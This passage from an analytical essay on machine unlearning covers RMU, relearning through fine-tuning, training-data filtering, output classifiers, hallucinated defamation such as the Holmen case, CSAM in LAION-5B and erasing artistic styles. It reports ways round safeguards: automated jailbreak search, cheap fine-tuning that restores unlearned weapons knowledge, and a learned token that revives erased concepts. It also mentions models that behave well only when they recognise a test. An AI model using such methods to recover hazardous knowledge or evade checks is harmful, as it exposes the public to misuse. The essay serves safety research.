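O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25% by chance. A model that had lost its virology but kept its ordinary exam technique could therefore do well above chance. Zephyr's 31% after RMU suggests that it had become unable to deal with the topic at all, rather than just forgetting it.

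Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of the effect of methods like RMU comes from noise added to the model's activity when it detects a hazardous context, and less from a loss of the knowledge itself. RMU also left 84% of the answers about invented authors recoverable in the test by Gupta and colleagues.

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for prompts that break a model's safeguards got past the original Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps, while an unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. However, they ran the search on only one prompt each from biology and cybersecurity, again with an early version of the method, and a scrambled model would also produce gibberish.

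Much of the later work refines RMU. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds partly on a variant that adjusts c to the size of the model's activations, since a fixed target can be too small to disrupt large activations. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) replaces the random direction with one that acts on selected features. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU and slightly better general knowledge on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and on Yi-34B. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) combines erasure with refusal and still uses Zephyr, a model from 2023, for its WMDP test.

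These scores have little room to improve, because RMU had already brought Zephyr to within about six points of chance. Whether the knowledge stays removed matters more.

### One book's worth of further training

Anyone with access to a model's parameters can fine-tune it on texts of their choice. O'Brien and colleagues report that this consistently undid earlier safeguards within several hundred training steps, and often fewer. According to Barez and colleagues, a small amount of harmless text unrelated to the removed subject can be enough. A firm that fine-tunes an unlearned model for customer service could therefore restore the dangerous knowledge unintentionally.

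One explanation is that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin layer of new behaviour on top of a model's abilities, so a little more fine-tuning can remove it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives a more specific explanation for RMU, which pushes a model's activations largely along the directions in which they vary most, where changes are easy to reverse. The paper proposes a variant that pushes only along directions in which they vary little.

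Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured durability using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the text from a set of educational web pages and trained language models from scratch on the rest. Then they measured how much medical research text each model needed in fine-tuning before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered pages. The table shows their largest models, which have about a billion parameters. The "rise in loss" columns compare each model with the unfiltered one before any fine-tuning.

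| Method | Rise in loss, medical questions | Rise in loss, biology questions | Text needed to undo it (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Filtering out documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 |
| Filtering out single tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Filtering out documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 |

Before the fine-tuning, RMU looked like the most thorough method because its model did worst on medical questions. But fine-tuning on 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, was enough to undo the unlearning.

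In Glarou and Jaggi's own method, shown in the last row, every 50 ordinary training steps were followed by one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent tends to badly damage a finished model, but it did little harm here, presumably because the ordinary training that followed each step could repair the damage. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in their smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's original training data.

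Li and colleagues intended unlearning mainly for models that a company keeps on its own servers. If a customer fine-tunes such a model through the company's interface, the company can apply unlearning again to remove the dangerous knowledge before the customer can use the model. A company cannot do this with a model whose parameters are public, nor can it recall the copies. Unlearning may still keep the knowledge from people who use a public model without modifying it, but it is a weak obstacle to anyone who is able to train the model.

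### Leaving the text out from the start

A developer can also try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues did this for models with 6.9 billion parameters, using a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches every document for words from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which was the case for about 92% of the main training documents.
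2. A small language model reads the rest and estimates whether each one contains the unwanted knowledge. The program drops documents that score above a threshold.

Running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version of the filter, which used only the blocklist, removed 8.4% of the main training documents. The resulting models showed no loss of ability outside biology.

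O'Brien and colleagues also tested each possible answer without showing the others, so that models couldn't use clues in the choices. The filtered models then did no better than chance. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after training could withstand.

This result seems to contradict Glarou and Jaggi, who could undo filtering with 0.1 million tokens. The results probably differ mostly because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the model predicted medical text well, which a model can learn to do partly by picking up the vocabulary and style of research papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested particular facts, which take more training text to learn. They also used larger models and a narrower subject.

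O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much, since an attacker who can run 100 can easily run more. They expect collecting good texts on a truly dangerous subject to be harder, since it could take expert help and tens of thousands of dollars.

Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, a weakness that more training data can't fix. When O'Brien and colleagues included a research abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A model with a search tool could find such texts by itself, though the user could then find them too. Circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that also scrambles activations on harmful texts, made models fail even when the prompt contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking worked best together, but even the combination didn't withstand an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the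 text.

The same researchers tried adding false information about the subject to the training data. This did not help, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false texts about biology made the models more familiar with its concepts, and so better at guessing.

Filtering whole documents is also crude. GPT-2 learned basic French from the occasional French sentence in its English training documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. A document-filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical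 exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

That large difference in training compute does not carry over to fine-tuning. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, fine-tuning needed only about twice as much text to undo token filtering as to undo document filtering.

Every filter also makes mistakes, letting dangerous text through if it is lenient and removing useful text if it is strict. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes to confine the unwanted knowledge to certain parameters during training and then delete them, much as REM does with poisoned pictures. When used to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this method balanced forgetting and retention better than filtering did, and it coped better with mislabelled texts.

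### Refusals and filters

The protection that takes the least effort is to train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. The model keeps the knowledge, so it can still answer a virologist's harmless questions well, but a user who gets past the refusals can also get all the dangerous knowledge. An automated search got past Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps.

Removing knowledge could make refusals worse, since a model may need to understand a request to recognize that it is dangerous. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The models with token filtering learned to refuse them better than the unfiltered model did.

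Filters around the model are harder to get past. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic report that their filters reduced the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also made the model refuse 0.38 percentage points more ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running it. Rathi and Radford point out that people have found easy ways around such defences. But a company can update a filter within days of finding a new way around it, whereas filtering the training data again means training a new model.

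A company that runs its own model can combine all of these measures. For a public model, which people can run without external filters, the evidence best supports filtering the training data.

### Defenders need the same knowledge

Someone who designs vaccines needs to know how viruses spread, and someone who secures a power station needs to know how attackers break in. Unlearning removes this knowledge for them as well as for people who would misuse it. Barez and colleagues add that it can leave gaps in the model's own abilities. An assistant that has unlearned how security holes work may write programs that contain them and fail to detect them in other people's programs.

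Li and colleagues suggest offering the public an unlearned model and giving the complete one to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. O'Brien and colleagues would keep the sensitive facts in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users. This relies on the filtered models' ability to use information in the prompt. Both arrangements require somebody to decide whom to trust, and neither works if the complete model or the database becomes public.

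A more basic objection is that dangerous abilities can arise from harmless facts. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from a capability, which draws on many facts and skills. A model that has unlearned one way of breaking into a computer may work it out again from ordinary programming concepts.

Whether an answer is dangerous also depends on what the user already knows. Bogen and colleagues describe someone who has the recipe for a toxic molecule and asks the model only to explain the difficult parts, or who lacks a single reaction that is harmless by itself. They also mention models that suggest new medicines, which are built to make chemistry easier. Only laboratory work and trials can establish whether a suggested molecule is helpful or harmful. They compare the hope for a model that can do "everything but X" to the hope for a computer that can run every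 program except the bad ones. To illustrate the tradeoff between safety and generality, they give the example of a toaster, which can't design a bioweapon but can do little besides make toast.

This is a strong reason not to expect a guarantee, but a weaker reason not to try removing the knowledge. Much of the concern is about untrained people, who may get much less use than an expert would from a model that leaves out some of the steps. *Deep Ignorance* also shows that a developer can take out a narrow body of facts without losing the model's broader knowledge of biology. The experiment doesn't establish whether a more capable model could derive the missing facts from what it kept, because multiple-choice questions hardly test this.

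### Toxic and biased language

A model needs no special knowledge to be offensive, so there are no particular facts to remove. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) tried to change the tendency to be offensive directly. They applied task arithmetic, the subtraction described earlier, to GPT-2, using highly toxic online comments as the unwanted material. An automatic classifier then rated the models' text.

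The share of toxic texts fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose only slightly, from 16.4 to 16.9. Training on inoffensive comments instead reduced the toxic share to 1.8%, and gradient ascent destroyed the model's ability to write. The toxic comments only had to be typical of toxic language, so nobody had to find the texts from which GPT-2 had learned it.

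Barez and colleagues describe work by Yu and colleagues, who identified the neurons most responsible for biased answers and applied gradient ascent only to those neurons. This limits the damage to the model's other behaviour, provided that the bias is concentrated in a few neurons.

Data filtering, the most durable method for scientific knowledge, works less well for harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data without toxic text, and then trained to behave safely, were sometimes easier to provoke than models trained on unfiltered data. In their own tests of one such set of models, filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that a model has to learn what toxic language is to avoid it, whereas precise facts come from a few documents and are hard to reconstruct without them. The *International AI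 Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Barez and colleagues doubt that unlearning can reliably correct a model's values, which they think emerge from its knowledge and abilities as a whole. They see more promise in removing what a model knows about its own situation, such as how its developer trains and tests it. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test might then show how it would behave outside one. This is still a proposal, and the model might still work out from the conversation that it is being tested.

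### What developers report

Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers do at least basic safety filtering of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several had mentioned this filtering publicly, but none had said precisely what or how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

In describing what companies do, neither paper mentions a released model that a developer has put through unlearning for safety. It is unclear whether any system card from 2026 (the safety report that accompanies a new model) reports such unlearning.

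## Cases that fall under both headings, and conflicts between claims

A man who withdraws his photographs wants his data removed from a model, while a company that finds doctored road signs in its training data wants its model to work properly. Some complaints involve both aims. A person may have a legal right even though no training example contains what she objects to, or the law may require a removal that nobody has requested and that does not solve the problem.

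### A murder that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the answer, he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. These claims were false, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025), an Austrian organisation that brings privacy cases, complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf.

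Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them rectified, and Article 5 obliges controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify such data without delay. Holmen therefore has a data subject's claim, as in access revocation, but he wants an error corrected rather than data withdrawn. The complaint asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model until the results about him are accurate, and it suggests a fine.

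Removal would probably achieve nothing here, because there may be no document that calls Holmen a murderer. A language model continues text with likely words, and web pages that explain who somebody is are mostly about people who have done something notable. A model trained on little text about a name can produce a plausible story of that kind. If OpenAI retrained its model without any of the pages that mention Holmen, the model would have even fewer facts about him and might produce more false claims.

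*Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025) describes a hypothetical case that looks similar but needs a different remedy. Someone posts false allegations of fraud against a man called Dorian on anonymous forums. The forums later delete the posts, but a developer has already trained a model on them, and the model strongly associates Dorian with fraud because his name is so unusual. Removing the posts from the training data and retraining would remove the source of the falsehood.

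A user who sees only one answer can't tell the two cases apart. Farquhar and colleagues offer a partial test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They put the same question to a model several times, group the answers by meaning, and calculate

H = − Σ p_c · ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. If ten answers about Dorian all mention fraud, H is zero. If ten answers about another man tell ten different stories, H is ln 10, or about 2.3, which suggests that the model is making them up. A low value is less informative, since a model can also settle on the same wrong guess every time. The developer would then have to search its training data for a source.

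Outsiders cannot do that search, and this was part of an earlier complaint. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the man. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date because it had no way to do so. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but this would also block all other information about him. It also failed to disclose what data it held on him or where they came from.

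Suppression has partly worked in Holmen's case. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks about a person, and the story no longer appears. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that the false data may still be in the model, and that the GDPR applies to data a company keeps internally as much as to data it shares.

That objection is strong for Dorian, because the model learned the allegations from somewhere. It is weaker for Holmen. If the model invented the story, its parameters contain only a tendency to make up crimes when it lacks information, not a false record of him. That tendency still matters because it could reappear whenever the model runs without web search. A fair test would therefore ask about him many times with search off. The model should pass if it answers that it has no information about Holmen, since that would be accurate and would not require OpenAI to collect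 more facts about a private man just to get his biography right. Schrems's case is easier in this respect, because the company could supply a correct date.

Holmen's complaint has also made removal more relevant. The complaint and the press coverage repeat the story to deny it, so the next model may well train on pages where his name and the word "murder" appear together. noyb adds that OpenAI trains on users' chats by default, which could include the original conversation.

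Neither complaint has led to a decision. The Austrian authority concluded in September 2024 that it could not decide the birth-date case alone. By December 2025 the case was with the Irish authority, and noyb's tracking page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending. Ireland has also taken over the Norwegian case as lead authority, and noyb listed that one as pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing.

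Even the first legal question, whether an invented statement about a person is personal data, is open to argument. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen argues that the answer depends on whether the statement looks like fact or fiction. By that standard, an invented murder story that gives a town, a year and a prison sentence should qualify. Outside Europe, four Canadian regulators concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI had broken privacy laws in developing and launching ChatGPT. Accuracy was one of the seven issues they examined (PPC Land, 2026).

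### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. The German non-profit LAION published it in 2022, and developers trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 3,226 entries suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), 1,008 of which outside organisations had confirmed. He mainly used software that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so nobody on his side had to look at the pictures.

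LAION took the dataset offline the same month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which left out 2,236 links, including the 1,008, that matched lists from child protection organisations. LAION treated 2,236 as an upper limit on the number of links that still led to such material, since many were probably dead.

Asking who makes the request is not useful here, because the children in the pictures are rarely in a position to write to a developer, and most will never learn that a dataset contained them. The law forbids possessing the images whether or not anyone complains. Liu's scheme would have to treat this as a correction, since nobody is revoking access, but the leniency he allows for corrections hardly fits it. The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million of the whole and presumably had a tiny effect on the quality of a model's pictures, but that is no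 reason to keep them.

Even without abuse images in its training data, a model that has learned from lawful pictures of children and lawful pornography may be able to combine the two. To remove that ability, a developer has to delete one of the two categories, including a great many legal pictures that no victim has asked about.

Stability AI did something like this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. It filtered explicit images out of the training data and trained the model from scratch, which made such content harder to generate, as Aslam and colleagues describe. This was a year before Thiel's report, so it was not a response to his findings. The filtering also made the model worse in some ways that users noticed, and Stability AI relaxed the filter in version 2.1 about two weeks later.

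Output filters gave little protection because Stable Diffusion's parameters were public. Thiel recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. Runway, which had published that version, removed it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024. But copies still circulate, and cleaning the dataset or releasing a better successor doesn't affect them.

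Testing whether a model can produce abuse images is harder than testing for other dangerous abilities, because a tester who gets the model to produce them could be committing a crime. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law that would let authorised testers run such tests.

Shmatikov lists illegal outputs, with CSAM as his example, under correcting a model's behaviour. That category covers the model's ability to produce such material but not the images in its training set.

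### A style that no set of files exhausts

When Stability AI retrained its model without explicit pictures, it kept the works of artists who had objected to their use. Users still noticed that version 2.0 was worse at imitating Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy painter whose name they had often put in their prompts. *The Verge* reported at the time that the company had not filtered out any artists. Stability AI had replaced the component that turns prompts into numbers, and the new one connected artists' names with their pictures less well. Rutkowski's paintings could still influence the model, but the change had accidentally suppressed his style by making it harder to call up by name.

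An artist who complains about imitation may object that the company used her pictures without permission, which removing them from the model would address. She may also object that anyone can now order a picture that looks like hers for a few cents. Copyright protects particular pictures but generally not an artist's style, and in July 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend that Congress protect style.

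Removing an artist's pictures might not stop a model from imitating her style. Liu notes that artists can provide samples of their style but can't collect all their work on the internet, let alone adaptations of it. The data may also include pictures by admirers who imitate her and by painters she learned from. She has no right to demand the deletion of her imitators' pictures, because those pictures belong to the imitators.

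One can suppress a style without having any of the artist's pictures. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and colleagues, 2023) does it with only a name. An image generator of this type starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Let ε(x) be the noise that the original model predicts in a half-finished picture x without a prompt, and ε(x, c) its prediction when the prompt is c, say "Van Gogh". The difference between them is the direction in which the name pushes the picture. The method trains a copy of the model so that, given the name, it predicts

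ε(x) − η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

where η sets the strength. For a single pixel, suppose the prediction is 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it. With η = 1, the new target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the name now pushes the picture away from Van Gogh. Later in 2023, Pham and colleagues showed in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* that people could bring erased concepts back by constructing a new "word" for them from a few sample pictures. The model had lost the link to the name and kept much of the ability.

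OpenAI's image generator refuses prompts that ask for the style of a living artist by name but allows broader studio styles. This rule is easy to apply and gives the artist some protection, but a user can still get around it by describing her brushwork and colours. If the company tried to block every picture that resembled hers, it would also block pictures in the styles of similar painters, including those who influenced her.

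Aslam and colleagues see Stability AI's choices as evidence that companies often could do more. They argue that moral demands are limited to what someone is able to do. Nobody can make a friend forget an embarrassing evening, but a company can retrain a model, so people can fairly demand it. Stability AI had just shown that it could leave out a whole category of pictures. The argument is persuasive for the artists' own works, at least when the company is retraining anyway and the extra cost is small. Filtering captions by artists' names would have found many of the works, though not those captioned without a name. The argument gives less support to the objection to imitation, since a model might still be able to copy an artist's style after all the artist's works were deleted.

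Imitation also doesn't fit the idea of model correction very well. The company with the road signs wants its model's fault repaired, but a company that sells pictures, and its customers, may consider the ability to paint like a famous artist one of its model's attractions. The two sides disagree about whether there is a fault to correct.

### Withdrawals that come mostly from one group

Honouring one person's request can also make a model worse for somebody else. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 photographs in the age classifier's training set show people over 70. If 300 of those people and 100 younger people withdraw their photographs, the company loses 4% of its data but 60% of its pictures of people over 70, whose share of the training set falls from 5% to about 2%.

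The average accuracy will hardly show the damage. If the classifier is right for 90% of younger people and 85% of those over 70, and 5% of the people it judges are over 70, then its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 85 = 89.75%. If accuracy for the older group then falls to 65%, the overall figure is still 88.75%. (All these accuracies are invented.)

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal and colleagues trained networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, using sets in which women made up 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the patients. When only a quarter of the patients were of one sex, the networks were on average significantly worse at diagnosing that sex than networks trained on equal numbers of men and women. No patients had withdrawn their data, but a hospital would have to retrain on a similarly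 unbalanced set if large numbers of its female patients withdrew theirs.

An unlearning method can't avoid this fault by imitating retraining more closely, because the retrained model has it too. The removal succeeds by its own standard, but the model now needs correction. The photographs' value doesn't entitle the company to refuse the requests. It can recruit more volunteers over 70, or give the remaining 200 photographs more weight in training, although the model may then memorise them.

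Some developers train models with a penalty for unequal results between groups. The penalty compares people in different groups with each other, so no single person has a separate term in the formula that a developer could subtract to remove that person's data. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (Oesterling and colleagues, 2023) provides a removal method with a statistical guarantee that works with such a penalty.

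Deletion may also protect members of small groups less well. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, planted personal details in training text to represent minority groups, then had language models unlearn them. At least 20% more information about these details leaked than tests on randomly chosen data would suggest. Models tend to memorise unusual examples more strongly, so approximate methods may work worst for the people with the most to remove.

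### Filters that need what they block

A filter for Susan's telephone number has to contain the number, and the filter for GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has the same problem on a larger scale. According to Aslam and colleagues, GitHub added the filter, and left the model as it was, after users found that Copilot could reproduce public code almost exactly without the attribution or other terms that the licences required. The filter compares suggestions with known public code, so it needs a searchable record of that code. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook asked people to upload their intimate pictures to a special tool so that the company could find and block copies that others had posted without consent.

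Fingerprints reduce the problem for exact copies. A person can compute a picture's fingerprint on her own phone and send only that, and the company can then recognise the picture without having it. This works less well for names because, although a program can't run the calculation backwards, it can compute the fingerprints of ten million common names and see which ones are on the list. A secret key stops outsiders from doing this, but not the company. Fingerprints also don't detect paraphrases, such as a reworded account of Dorian's alleged fraud.

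The conflict is tolerable in most cases. Marketing firms keep lists of people who want no more letters, because a firm that deleted a person's record completely might buy her address again the next month. A list of blocked names can serve the same purpose if the company uses it for nothing else, but the company then can't honestly tell people on the list that it holds nothing about them.

### Evidence that users had deleted

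In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the newspaper's effort to withdraw its articles conflicted with users' deletion of their chats. The newspaper wanted to show that ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and the evidence was in those users' chats. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The newspaper argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats.

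OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users, who weren't parties to the case. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved on 9 October. The agreement excluded certain accounts the newspaper had flagged, and the logs already saved stayed available for the case. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein confirmed this in January 2026.

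For more than four months, the order put rights holders' wish to prove what had happened to their articles ahead of users' wish to have their own words deleted. The order concerned stored chats, not a model's parameters, but the same conflict arises when someone wants to prove that a model once contained her data. She may need the old model and training set as evidence, while other people whose data is in that set are waiting for the company to destroy both. The compromise in this case limited the purpose, the duration and finally the sample. A court could similarly have a company preserve an old model, without using it, until a lawsuit ends.

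### Requests made in bad faith

Because deletion changes a model, someone may try to damage a model by requesting deletions. A false request can remove data the requester does not own. A real contributor can also request deletion of their own data solely to make the model worse, perhaps for a particular group. Aslam and colleagues worry that powerful people could use unlearning to manipulate what the public can find out.

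A company therefore has good reason to check who is requesting removal, whether the data are theirs and whether the law entitles them to it. It should also test the new model on each group separately before release and look closely at sudden clusters of requests.

To check that a face in a photograph is yours, the company needs another photograph of your face. Under the GDPR, a controller may ask for more information only if it has reasonable doubts about someone's identity, and demanding a passport from everyone would deter honest people. Keeping the old model in case the new one is damaged is the safest engineering practice, but switching back to it would put the withdrawn data back in use. A valid request stays valid even if it is made out of spite. The company must delete the data the law requires it to delete, though it may look for other data to repair the damage to the model.

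### Exclusive classes or two questions

The main argument for putting each of these cases into a single family is that it would hold companies to a clear standard of evidence. Each family has its own standard, and a company that has to declare which one applies can't quietly answer a removal request with a filter. A legislator could set a deadline and demand proof for access revocation, and leave model correction to testing. Simple cases do fit into a single family.

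The problem is that the remedy then depends on the label. If Holmen's complaint counts as access revocation, OpenAI must remove training data that may not exist. If it counts as model correction, Liu's leniency applies, and Holmen, whom a chatbot called a murderer, has to hope that OpenAI chooses to fix the error. The LAION images have to be in both families, because putting them in only one would leave out one of the two duties.

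Liu himself calls the families "motivations", and a person can have more than one. Read like this, they become two questions to ask about every request:

1. Must particular data come out of the model, whoever asks for it?
2. Does the model do or know something that it should not?

| Case | Must data come out? | Is there a fault? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man withdraws his correctly labelled photographs | Yes, if the law covers the model | No | Remove them, and don't judge success by his age estimate |
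| The company finds a tenth of the doctored road signs | No | Yes | Repair the model, including the effect of the other nine tenths |
| Holmen | Only if a source turns up | Yes | Make the false statements stop, with web search switched off too |
| Dorian | Yes | Yes | Remove the posts, then test what the model says about him |
| Abuse images in LAION-5B | Yes | Yes | Remove the images and, separately, the ability |
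| The artist | Perhaps, for her own pictures | Disputed | Decide about the pictures without waiting for agreement about the style |
| A minister wants an accurate report of his current bribery trial gone | No | No | Refuse |

The minister's request would be awkward for anyone with only two classes, since each of them assumes that something ought to change.

Asking both questions takes more work, and a company could answer the easier one thoroughly and the harder one in a sentence. It also doesn't resolve conflicts between the answers, as when people over 70 withdraw their photographs and the classifier gets worse for those who stay. Sorting cases into exclusive classes doesn't resolve these conflicts either, and it makes them harder to see, because the legal department handles the withdrawal while the engineers handle the drop in accuracy.

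The remedy for the first drawback is to accept no answer to one question as evidence on the other. Aslam and colleagues recommend something similar. They want developers to state whether they are retraining without the data, approximately unlearning them or only suppressing them, and to justify any choice weaker than retraining. Developers would make this statement after the two questions are answered, once it is clear what they owe and to whom. Under this remedy, the Irish authority would have OpenAI search its training data for the story about Holmen before deciding what to order.
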